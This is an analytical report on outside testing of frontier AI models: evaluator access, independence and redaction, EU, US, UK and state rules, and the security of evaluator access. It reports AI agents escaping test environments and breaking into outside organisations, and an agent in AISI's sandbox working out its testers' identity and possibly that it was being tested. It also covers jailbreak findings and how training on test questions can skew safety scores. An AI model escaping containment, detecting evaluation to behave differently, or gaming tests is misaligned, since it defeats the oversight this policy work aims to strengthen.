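The three conditions protect against different failures. Poor access can make a dangerous model look safe. Without independence, the evaluator may have reasons to go easy on the developer. Without transparency, nobody else can tell whether either problem occurred. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. METR's autumn work at Anthropic, for instance, had unusually good access and fairly good independence, but the public could see little of the evidence.

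A voluntary minimum for access works only if evaluators refuse terms below it. Suppose a developer offers such terms to five evaluators, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If one does, the developer can announce that it had an outside test, and readers, journalists and governments would have to ask whether the test met the minimum.

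### Two arrangements from 2025

During the GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI assured METR in writing that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. A written statement commits a company more than silence does, and a false one would damage OpenAI if it were discovered. But OpenAI decided what counted as a contradiction. If METR had estimated that a model could do two-hour tasks and OpenAI had seen it do a few four-hour ones, OpenAI's staff could have disagreed in good faith about whether the results conflicted.

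The British and American government institutes also worked on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the institutes' testing before release found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This kind of arrangement suits both sides, because the developer learns about weaknesses while it can still fix them. The public learns little from such work, because the details of a jailbreak are dangerous until the developer has fixed it, and often afterwards if other models share the weakness. Readers mostly learn that the institutes found problems and the developer fixed them, and have to trust that nobody left out an unfixed problem.

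Governments don't need a developer's money and have other ways to apply pressure, but they still need the developer's cooperation where the law doesn't compel access. If a public institute embarrasses a company, the company may delay its next invitation or not send one.

### What can a reader conclude after redaction?

METR's autumn assessment examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment is broader than most capability-specific evaluations, but it is the clearest public example of how redaction affects a finding. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

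METR could freely share the highest-level conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. A table in the report lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

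The published part supports a weaker conclusion than METR's. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval excludes uncertainty about the method. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Without relying on METR's judgement, a reader can conclude that progress probably sped up, but not that its pace doubled.

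METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate if the overall pace doubled, or to 1.24 times if it rose to only 1.3 times. Readers can't check the 80% against the hidden evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagree about the figure, so it is best treated as informed opinion.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. His agreement adds a little support, but it is not independent confirmation because he and METR both relied on Anthropic's data.

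The assessment revealed that AI may have been speeding up Anthropic's research more than the company's public documents suggested. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same document Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but most readers would probably have imagined one well below two.

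Redaction does more harm in a report on Anthropic's internal research data than in a report on a typical hacking test, because nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the analysis. If a developer removes the details of an attack from a report on GPT-6 Astra, another evaluator with access can still repeat the test. A right to redact therefore needs stronger safeguards where the evaluator's report is the only outside evidence.

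A developer can hide as much by narrowing an assessment's scope as by redacting its findings. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on this and disclosed the change. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic had an innocent reason, but they know not to treat the assessment as evidence about that division.

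### Do evaluators soften their findings?

METR has sharply criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see its criticism of the report as first issued.

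In November METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more consequential point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left this out.

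METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected both the design of the four-company exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but an evaluator under pressure may start to judge unwelcome claims to be weaker than they are.

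The evidence suggests that evaluators' dependence on developers affects the details more than the main conclusions, at least at METR. The public record may still be too favourable, because nobody can count the companies that withdrew silently or the evaluators that were never invited back. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic chose to invite repeated criticism, so its case may not represent other developers.

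When evaluators soften their reports to protect future access, the main effect is that clean reports become less reassuring. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious problem, and that a candid evaluator would report it 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a problem is about 2%. If the wish for future access reduces the reporting rate to 50%, that chance is about 11%. A critical report from the same evaluator is just as credible as before, and perhaps more so, because the evaluator had a reason not to write it.

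### Would the proposed remedies help?

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for leading developers to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the first capital coming from the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators would then not depend on fees from the companies they test. The proposal describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR is an exception, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. But METR takes no money from AI companies and still felt pressure to maintain relationships with them, which suggests that a pooled fund would solve the smaller part of the problem, because developers would still control access. The fund's managers would also need to be independent of the companies that paid into it.

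Standard contracts address access more directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. It also recommends requiring disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before staff move between companies and auditors. The waiting period would have been relevant to METR's autumn assessment, because one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work, and METR disclosed the matter. This is a reasonable way to handle a conflict after it arises, but a ban on job talks during an assessment would be safer.

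Publishing the terms is the easiest remedy and needs no new institution. Readers who know that a developer could edit a report, or leave the project without announcing it, can give the report less weight. Publication does the developer little harm, because the terms rarely contain trade secrets.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence too. She argues that outside scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's autumn assessment, published six weeks later, shows how extensive that redaction can be.

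When evidence has to stay secret, someone besides the developer's management needs to read the full version. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Evaluators would then have reason to fear being too lenient as well as too harsh.

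This is the most promising answer to the fear of losing access, provided that the supervisor can inspect the redacted evidence. But it would not make an audit conclusive. The paper defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the first. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors also work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work and influence from such a system. That is a reason to examine the proposal's drawbacks carefully. Auditing is especially burdensome if only some companies take part, because the careful ones take on work and expense that their competitors avoid.

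### Experts without an invitation

Most virologists, chemists and security researchers will never negotiate a contract with an AI developer. Some can instead apply for access through a programme such as Anthropic's Defense Access. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would make it harder for a developer to reject its critics quietly.

Everyone else has to use an ordinary account. A useful safety test often looks like misuse, because the tester has to ask for dangerous help or try to get past the safeguards. The developer may respond by closing the account or making the model refuse more requests. The tester may also have broken the terms of service and, depending on the country and the method, a law against unauthorised access to computers.

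A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who test in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting safety researchers who follow established best practices, without creating a gap in liability. The requirement to follow best practices is necessary because a criminal could otherwise claim to have been doing research. Sensible rules would require testers to use only their own accounts, stop if they reach other people's data, report findings promptly and keep dangerous outputs private.

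A developer can promise not to sue these testers or close their accounts, but the promise doesn't bind prosecutors or the owner of another system that the model attacks during a test. Full protection therefore needs legislation as well as company policy. Biology tests need stricter rules than software tests, because proof that a model gives dangerous instructions may contain those instructions.

Testers also need somewhere to send their findings. Software companies have long accepted reports of security flaws, but a flaw in a model is often harder to reproduce. If a jailbreak works in 3% of attempts, a developer who tries it ten times has about a 74% chance of seeing every attempt fail, and may dismiss the report. The tester should record the model version, the date, the exact prompts, and the number of attempts and successes. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a shared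 reporting channel would alert everyone affected sooner than separate reports would.

The developer should also confirm that it has received the report, give a date for its decision and let the tester publish a safe account afterwards. It needs enough staff to sort useful reports from weak ones, or it will have the same kind of backlog that AI-generated reports have created for open-source maintainers.

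## What access do governments require or arrange?

Under private contracts, the developer mostly decides who tests a model and for how long. Governments have begun to take over some of these decisions. The European Union (EU) requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and its regulator can demand access. The United States and the United Kingdom mostly ask developers to cooperate. California requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outsiders took part in their tests, and New York is due to follow in January 2027.

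| Arrangement | Who tests | What access they get | Is it compulsory? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators chosen by the developer | "Adequate" access, normally for at least four weeks | For companies that sign; others must meet the same legal duties another way | The developer's summary |
| The EU's own evaluations | The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | Up to everything an employee can use | Yes | No results so far |
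| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, with the National Security Agency deciding | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | No | Almost nothing |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Its own specialists | Whatever the developer agrees to | No | Some reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own specialists and partners | Whatever the developer agrees to | No | Many reports, without dangerous details |
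| California and New York laws | Whoever the developer chooses, if anyone | No right of access | Disclosure is, testing by outsiders isn't | How far outsiders were involved |

### What the European Code of Practice asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission, these are only a few companies, those with the most advanced models. The Act requires them to evaluate their models and reduce the risks but gives little detail, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) always requires developers to assess four risks: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

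Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing gives a company a clearer way to comply, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence that it has obeyed the Act.

For each systemic risk, a signatory must have both its own staff and independent outsiders test the model, unless an exception applies. The outsiders need expertise in the relevant field and experience in evaluating models, so a virologist who has never tested an AI model would have to work with someone who has. They must also have information security measures and agree to protect commercial secrets.

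Appendix 3 of the Code entitles these evaluators to "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. This can include activations, gradients, output probabilities, reasoning traces and the model version with the fewest safeguards, but developers must provide these only "as appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

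This definition is flexible, which makes sense because a hacking test may not need gradients. But the Code defines "best practice" as the methods that *developers* accept as best. If all the leading developers decided that a week of queries was enough, an evaluator would find it harder to use that part of the definition to get more access. Charnock and colleagues' three access levels, AL1 to AL3, are one attempt to make the wording more concrete, but they have no legal force.

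The Code also says evaluators should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. A developer could reasonably allow less for repeating an automated set of questions, and would have to allow more for an eight-week laboratory trial. It would struggle to justify giving evaluators only three working days, as AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, if it relied on their work to satisfy the Code.

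Developers must also provide adequate computing, staff and engineering support. They may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which protects secret test questions.

### When a developer can do without outsiders

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. A model qualifies only if its developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, finds no material rise in its scores on quick benchmarks, and knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

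This means outsiders don't have to test every minor update. But a model that qualifies can apparently become the reference for the next one, once the developer has completed and reported its own assessment. If ten successive models each scored one point higher than the last, the tenth would score ten points higher than the last model an outsider had tested. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error, but does not clearly rule out this kind of drift.

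A developer can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones but failed to appoint any. Samwald and colleagues suggest a public call open for 20 business days as evidence of a proper search. The developer must then account for the lack of outside evidence when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so the exception may matter a lot. A developer could also benefit from offering poor terms, since evaluators' refusals would help it show that it couldn't find anyone. The regulator would therefore need to see the terms offered as well as the public call.

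By the time a model goes on sale, the developer must give an almost unredacted report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report includes the available outside evaluations, describes the access the evaluators had and explains why they were chosen. If nobody outside tested the model, the developer must explain which exception it used. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, so the Code doesn't amount to a licensing system in which officials approve each model before it is sold.

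The public gets much less information. Developers publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The Code doesn't require developers to name the evaluators in the summary or say how long they had.

The Code requires more access for outsiders after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its reasoning traces, if any, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not sue evaluators or block their accounts for testing in good faith, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour researchers have asked for, but they cover only evaluators, and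 the "similarly safe" exception applies here too.

### What the EU can demand for itself

Under the Code, the developer still picks its own examiner, but the AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the Act's two grounds for doing so: the information a company has supplied is not enough to judge whether the company obeys the law, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

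The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request, among other things, model weights, source code, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to change the model's state as it runs. The Commission can request every level of access that the developer's employees have, as long as the access fits the aims of the evaluation. It can also order the developer to switch off logging so that the developer doesn't learn the evaluation questions. No outside evaluator in the earlier cases had a right to this much access.

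The regulation may make it harder to find people who can use such access. When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, including developers other than the one under investigation. The most experienced evaluators are the most likely to have such contracts. A strict reading would exclude much of the field, although a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The AI Office is separately working on a way to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

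These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A spokesman threatened in September to restrict, withdraw or recall models if necessary (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

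Enforcement has been more cautious so far. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The questions covered external evaluation, security and monitoring. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information.

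Legal experts disagree about how far the Act reaches in these cases. One likely difficulty is that it excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion covers an agent that escapes from a simulated test and hacks a real company.

Staffing is also a problem, because a right to inspect model weights does little for the public until somebody uses it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. In November, three civil society groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to move from requests to evaluations and, where needed, to fines and removal from the market. Their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), also complains that the strictest duties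 depend on what developers declare about themselves.

### The American test and the role of the NSA

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system through which developers could share models before release.

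The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA share the main responsibility. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has the most important role. Its director consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. They get the model early to strengthen their defences, much as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing.

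The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so officials may have longer than a month before general release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would also be within the order's terms. The EU's period of 20 business days is about as long, but it is normally a minimum. TechTarget reported that an earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days.

The order doesn't specify what kind of access the government gets. It doesn't mention reasoning traces, fine-tuning or versions without safeguards, all of which can change a test's result. It also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at breaking into networks but very good at helping people grow pathogens would not qualify.

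The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework but did not release the document, the test's measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell which developers take part, how many models the NSA has tested or whether any test has changed a release.

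The order bars the use of its framework as a basis for compulsory licensing, but the government has other powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department did this in June using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, and that the restrictions lasted until 1 July. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" test. Companies that want government contracts have another reason to take part.

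### The civilian testing centre

The United States also has a civilian testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), which grew out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

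The centre can publish its results, as it has in joint reports with AISI, but the agreements don't require it to, and they give it no power to compel developers that haven't signed. Executive Order 14409 gives NIST only a consultative role, so the agency with the most public experience of testing models has less say over the new test than the NSA does.

### How much of the test has to be secret?

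There is a good case for keeping the test tasks classified. Publishing them would risk contamination, and could also expose unpatched software flaws or reveal to foreign governments which attacks the NSA considers hardest to stop. If the exact threshold were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below it.

None of this explains why the rest of the framework is secret. The government could publish the form of access it asks for, the number of models it has tested and the rules for choosing trusted partners without revealing any tasks. AISI described Zero Energy's design, defences and results in some detail but withheld anything that would help an attacker.

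The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly to the concentration of power in the NSA, which both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch its mistakes. It also objects that the criteria for trusted partners are not stated, although early access to a powerful model can be worth a great deal to a company.

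The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, cleared staff and experience with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

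Publishing the criteria is an easy improvement that poses almost no security risk. The case for the research centres is a little weaker because, although their contracts keep them independent of the developers, many depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. They would probably catch technical errors, such as a test that underestimates a model because of a poor harness, but they would be less likely to tell an important customer that its threshold was wrong. An assessor that reports to Congress would be better placed to do that.

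### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

AISI also depends on developers' consent. The British government signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. AISI doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, but it can't demand access to an unreleased model or a version with its safeguards off.

The voluntary approach has still produced the most useful public evidence of any government's arrangement, including the Zero Energy results, and has led developers to fix weaknesses in their safeguards. It has worked partly because AISI can offer tests, such as Zero Energy, that few companies could build themselves.

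In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but AISI had no legal power to demand access. This weakness in the arrangement affects more than that one model, because AISI can compare competing developers only if all of them take part.

### What California and New York ask

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing. They must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much third-party evaluators were involved.

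SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. A developer could comply by stating truthfully that no outsider had tested the model. The law also doesn't set a minimum testing period, describe what access an evaluator should have, require independence or protect an evaluator's right to publish. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, which METR could not always get them to do by private agreement.

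New York's legislature amended the state's RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It takes the same approach to outside evaluators, so a developer that complies with California's law on this point should have little extra to do.

SB 53 requires disclosure but does not provide access, which is almost the reverse of the federal order. Disclosure could still have some effect, because a large developer may not want to be the only one to report "none", and a false statement would break the law. The effect would be stronger if developers also had to report the number of days of testing, the model version and the safeguards in place. Without those details, a three-day test can look the same as a four-week one.

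### Does access have to be compulsory?

Britain's record is the best argument for voluntary access, because its published results are better than any the EU's legal powers have yet produced. A company that is legally required to give access might provide only what the rules demand and withhold its best harness and its engineers' advice. None of these cases shows a developer doing this, but the EU has barely begun to use its powers, so there has been little opportunity to see it.

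Mythos 5.1 is the best argument against a voluntary system. Such a system lets a developer leave out a tester when the test would be inconvenient, and the models that developers would rather not share may be the ones that most need testing. American experience supports this argument less clearly, because the US government has mixed invitations with threats and kept the results secret.

Access and skill both limit what testing can catch. Suppose that developers voluntarily submit half of the models that have a serious problem, and that expert testers catch the problem 90% of the time. They would then catch 45% of the dangerous models. A law that brought in every model would improve on this only if the official testers caught more than 45% of the problems, and it would double the result if they were as skilled as the experts in the voluntary system. The Commission's 36-person unit would be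 unlikely to match AISI's hacking tests on its own, so its power to appoint outside experts may be more valuable than its power to see source code.

Penalties also matter, because a developer racing to release a model might well decide that a fine of $1 million costs less than a month's delay. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of such a company's revenue. A bill that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced in September would create a federal AI Safety Board and, according to Mills, allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million over a year.

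The law could sensibly guarantee a minimum of access and leave the rest to agreements between developers and skilled testers. It could require developers to allow four weeks of testing before releasing any model that is a clear step up, provide a version without safeguards, and publish the terms. Agreements could add deeper access where checking a particular claim requires it. The EU is closest to this, and is now considering how to handle evaluators who work inside a company for months. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on what such evaluators should be able to see, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay their findings.

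## How is access kept secure?

Security has to protect the model, the test material and people not involved in the test. Any outside tester with access to an unreleased model could leak it, misuse it or have their login stolen, and developers cite such risks when they limit access. Testers also need to keep some material secret, such as unpublished test questions. In the summer of 2026, evaluators discovered that a model under test could act against people who had nothing to do with the test.

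### Seven risks to the model

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out the risks for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from leading AI developers. The paper covers closed models and private evaluators, so it leaves out government institutes such as AISI. It distinguishes seven risks:

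- **Model theft:** someone gets a working copy of the model. They may take its weights, the numbers that training produced, or use distillation, which means training another model on a large number of the original's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, and the change affects everyone who uses it afterwards.
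- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone releases sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker gets hold of a tester's login.
- **Access persistence:** a tester's access stays open after the work has ended, and somebody exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues treat "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven.

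Hurel and colleagues illustrate each risk with a real case, but they acknowledge that some of their threats are hypothetical, and few of the cases involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Others involve a company's own employee, ordinary customers or a model that was already open. There is therefore little public evidence that evaluators leak closed models. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody has to report such leaks and few evaluators have ever had access to a closed model's weights.

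Google funded the project, and developers stand to benefit if outside access looks dangerous. But the paper opposes blanket restrictions and argues that protections should match the kind of access.

### Reading the Access–Risk Matrix

The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are five of its eight rows, without the column for weaponisation:

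| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
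| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |

"High" means the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means it helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. A dash means "not applicable".

The risk of **theft through queries** is rated medium. A tester who can only send queries has no access to the weights, but could save the model's answers and train a copy on them. A cap on usage would slow this, but it would also make an honest test less precise. A better control is to review the pattern of queries, as Hurel and colleagues recommend. Someone copying the model wants answers on as many subjects as possible, whereas a tester who runs the same network attack 81 times produces a lot of text on one subject.

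**The risk of theft from reading the internals** is rated high because anyone who can read all the weights can copy them. A model with a trillion one-byte weights makes a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to copy over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing data from the test machines to one megabyte per second, copying takes more than 11 days, which gives the security staff a good chance of noticing. The limit hinders honest testers little if the analysis runs next to the model and only the results leave.

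**Evaluation data and accidental exposure** is also rated high. A misplaced file of earlier test results could show outsiders which attacks worked.

This last cell also shows a weakness of the matrix. The ratings describe how much the access contributes to an event, not how likely the event is or how much damage it would do. A leaked set of test results and a stolen model can both rate "high", although a developer can write new tests but can't recall a stolen model. The paper is also inconsistent about access to tools and connections, which include the tester's login tokens. An earlier table lists stolen logins as a risk of this access, but the matrix marks them as not applicable to it. The paper describes the ratings as indicative and the matrix as a living document, and the matrix is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

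### The Mythos Preview case

In April 2026, the same month Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, unauthorised users reached the model through a contractor's environment. This is less serious than theft of the weights, because a developer can cut off access. But Anthropic had restricted the model because of what a malicious user might do with it.

Hurel and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a contractor left open a folder listing the websites its workers should use when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models, though they report no evidence of misuse. A developer that guards its own systems well can still be exposed through a supplier that connects to them.

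Three ordinary controls address such cases, and all of them are long-established practice in computer security.

**Short-lived accounts** limit how long a stolen or forgotten login works. Suppose a leaked login is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 90 days to reach someone who wants to use it. If it expires after one day, the chance that it still works is about 1%. Expiry doesn't stop an intruder inside the contractor's network who steals each new login as it appears, so Hurel and colleagues also recommend physical security keys and security checks on contractors and evaluators before granting them access.

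**Least privilege** means that each account can do only what its owner's job requires. A contractor hired to grade answers about chemistry doesn't need an unreleased model that is good at hacking, so their account can't reach it. Someone who steals the login can get into only the grading work.

**Logging** records who did what. It can reveal an intrusion early, for instance when an account becomes active at an unusual hour, but only if somebody reads the logs. After an intrusion, the developer can use the logs to find out what the intruders asked the model to do, and therefore how much harm they could have done.

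None of these three controls reduces what an honest evaluator can learn, because a developer can apply them all and still let a tester read activations or fine-tune the model. The Mythos Preview case therefore supports stricter account management, but it is a weak reason to refuse deeper access.

### The tester's secrets

If an evaluator's questions end up in the next model's training data, that model's score can be too high or too low. For example, if a model could solve 40% of a set of 100 questions without having seen them, but has learned the answers to 30, its score rises to about 58% (30 plus 40% of the other 70).

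For a dangerous ability, the developer may prefer a *low* score. If it trained the model to refuse or fail those same 30 questions, the score would fall to 28%, although the model could do as much harm as before on any other question. The same thing would happen without any dishonesty if a safety team collected alarming prompts from its logs and trained the model to refuse them.

A contract can forbid the developer to train on the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the developer complied. The evaluator can hold half the questions in reserve and compare the model's scores on the used and reserved questions. With 50 questions in each half, however, this comparison would miss a rise from 40% to 58% slightly more than half the time.

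In *Position: Ensuring Mutual Privacy is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that effective outside testing requires "mutual privacy", meaning that the developer can keep its model from the evaluator and the evaluator can keep its tests from the developer. They also argue that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly. This seems right; most of the controls in the RUSI paper, for example, protect the developer's property. The imbalance probably reflects bargaining power, because a developer can withhold its model until it is satisfied, while an evaluator can't run its test without providing the questions.

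Some government evaluators have to protect secrets as well as the validity of a score, because a precise question about a nuclear weapon can itself reveal one.

The model under test can also uncover the evaluator's secrets. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of a timeline of the institute's research. An agent that can do this may also work out that it is being tested, and it could leak what it has learned if it can reach the internet.

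### Rules for dangerous answers

Someone who stole the transcripts of a successful test might get working attack code or a correct answer about growing a pathogen, without using the model or defeating its safeguards. They would also get the expert's marks on each answer. A novice usually can't tell which answers are right, so graded answers may be more useful to an attacker than access to the model.

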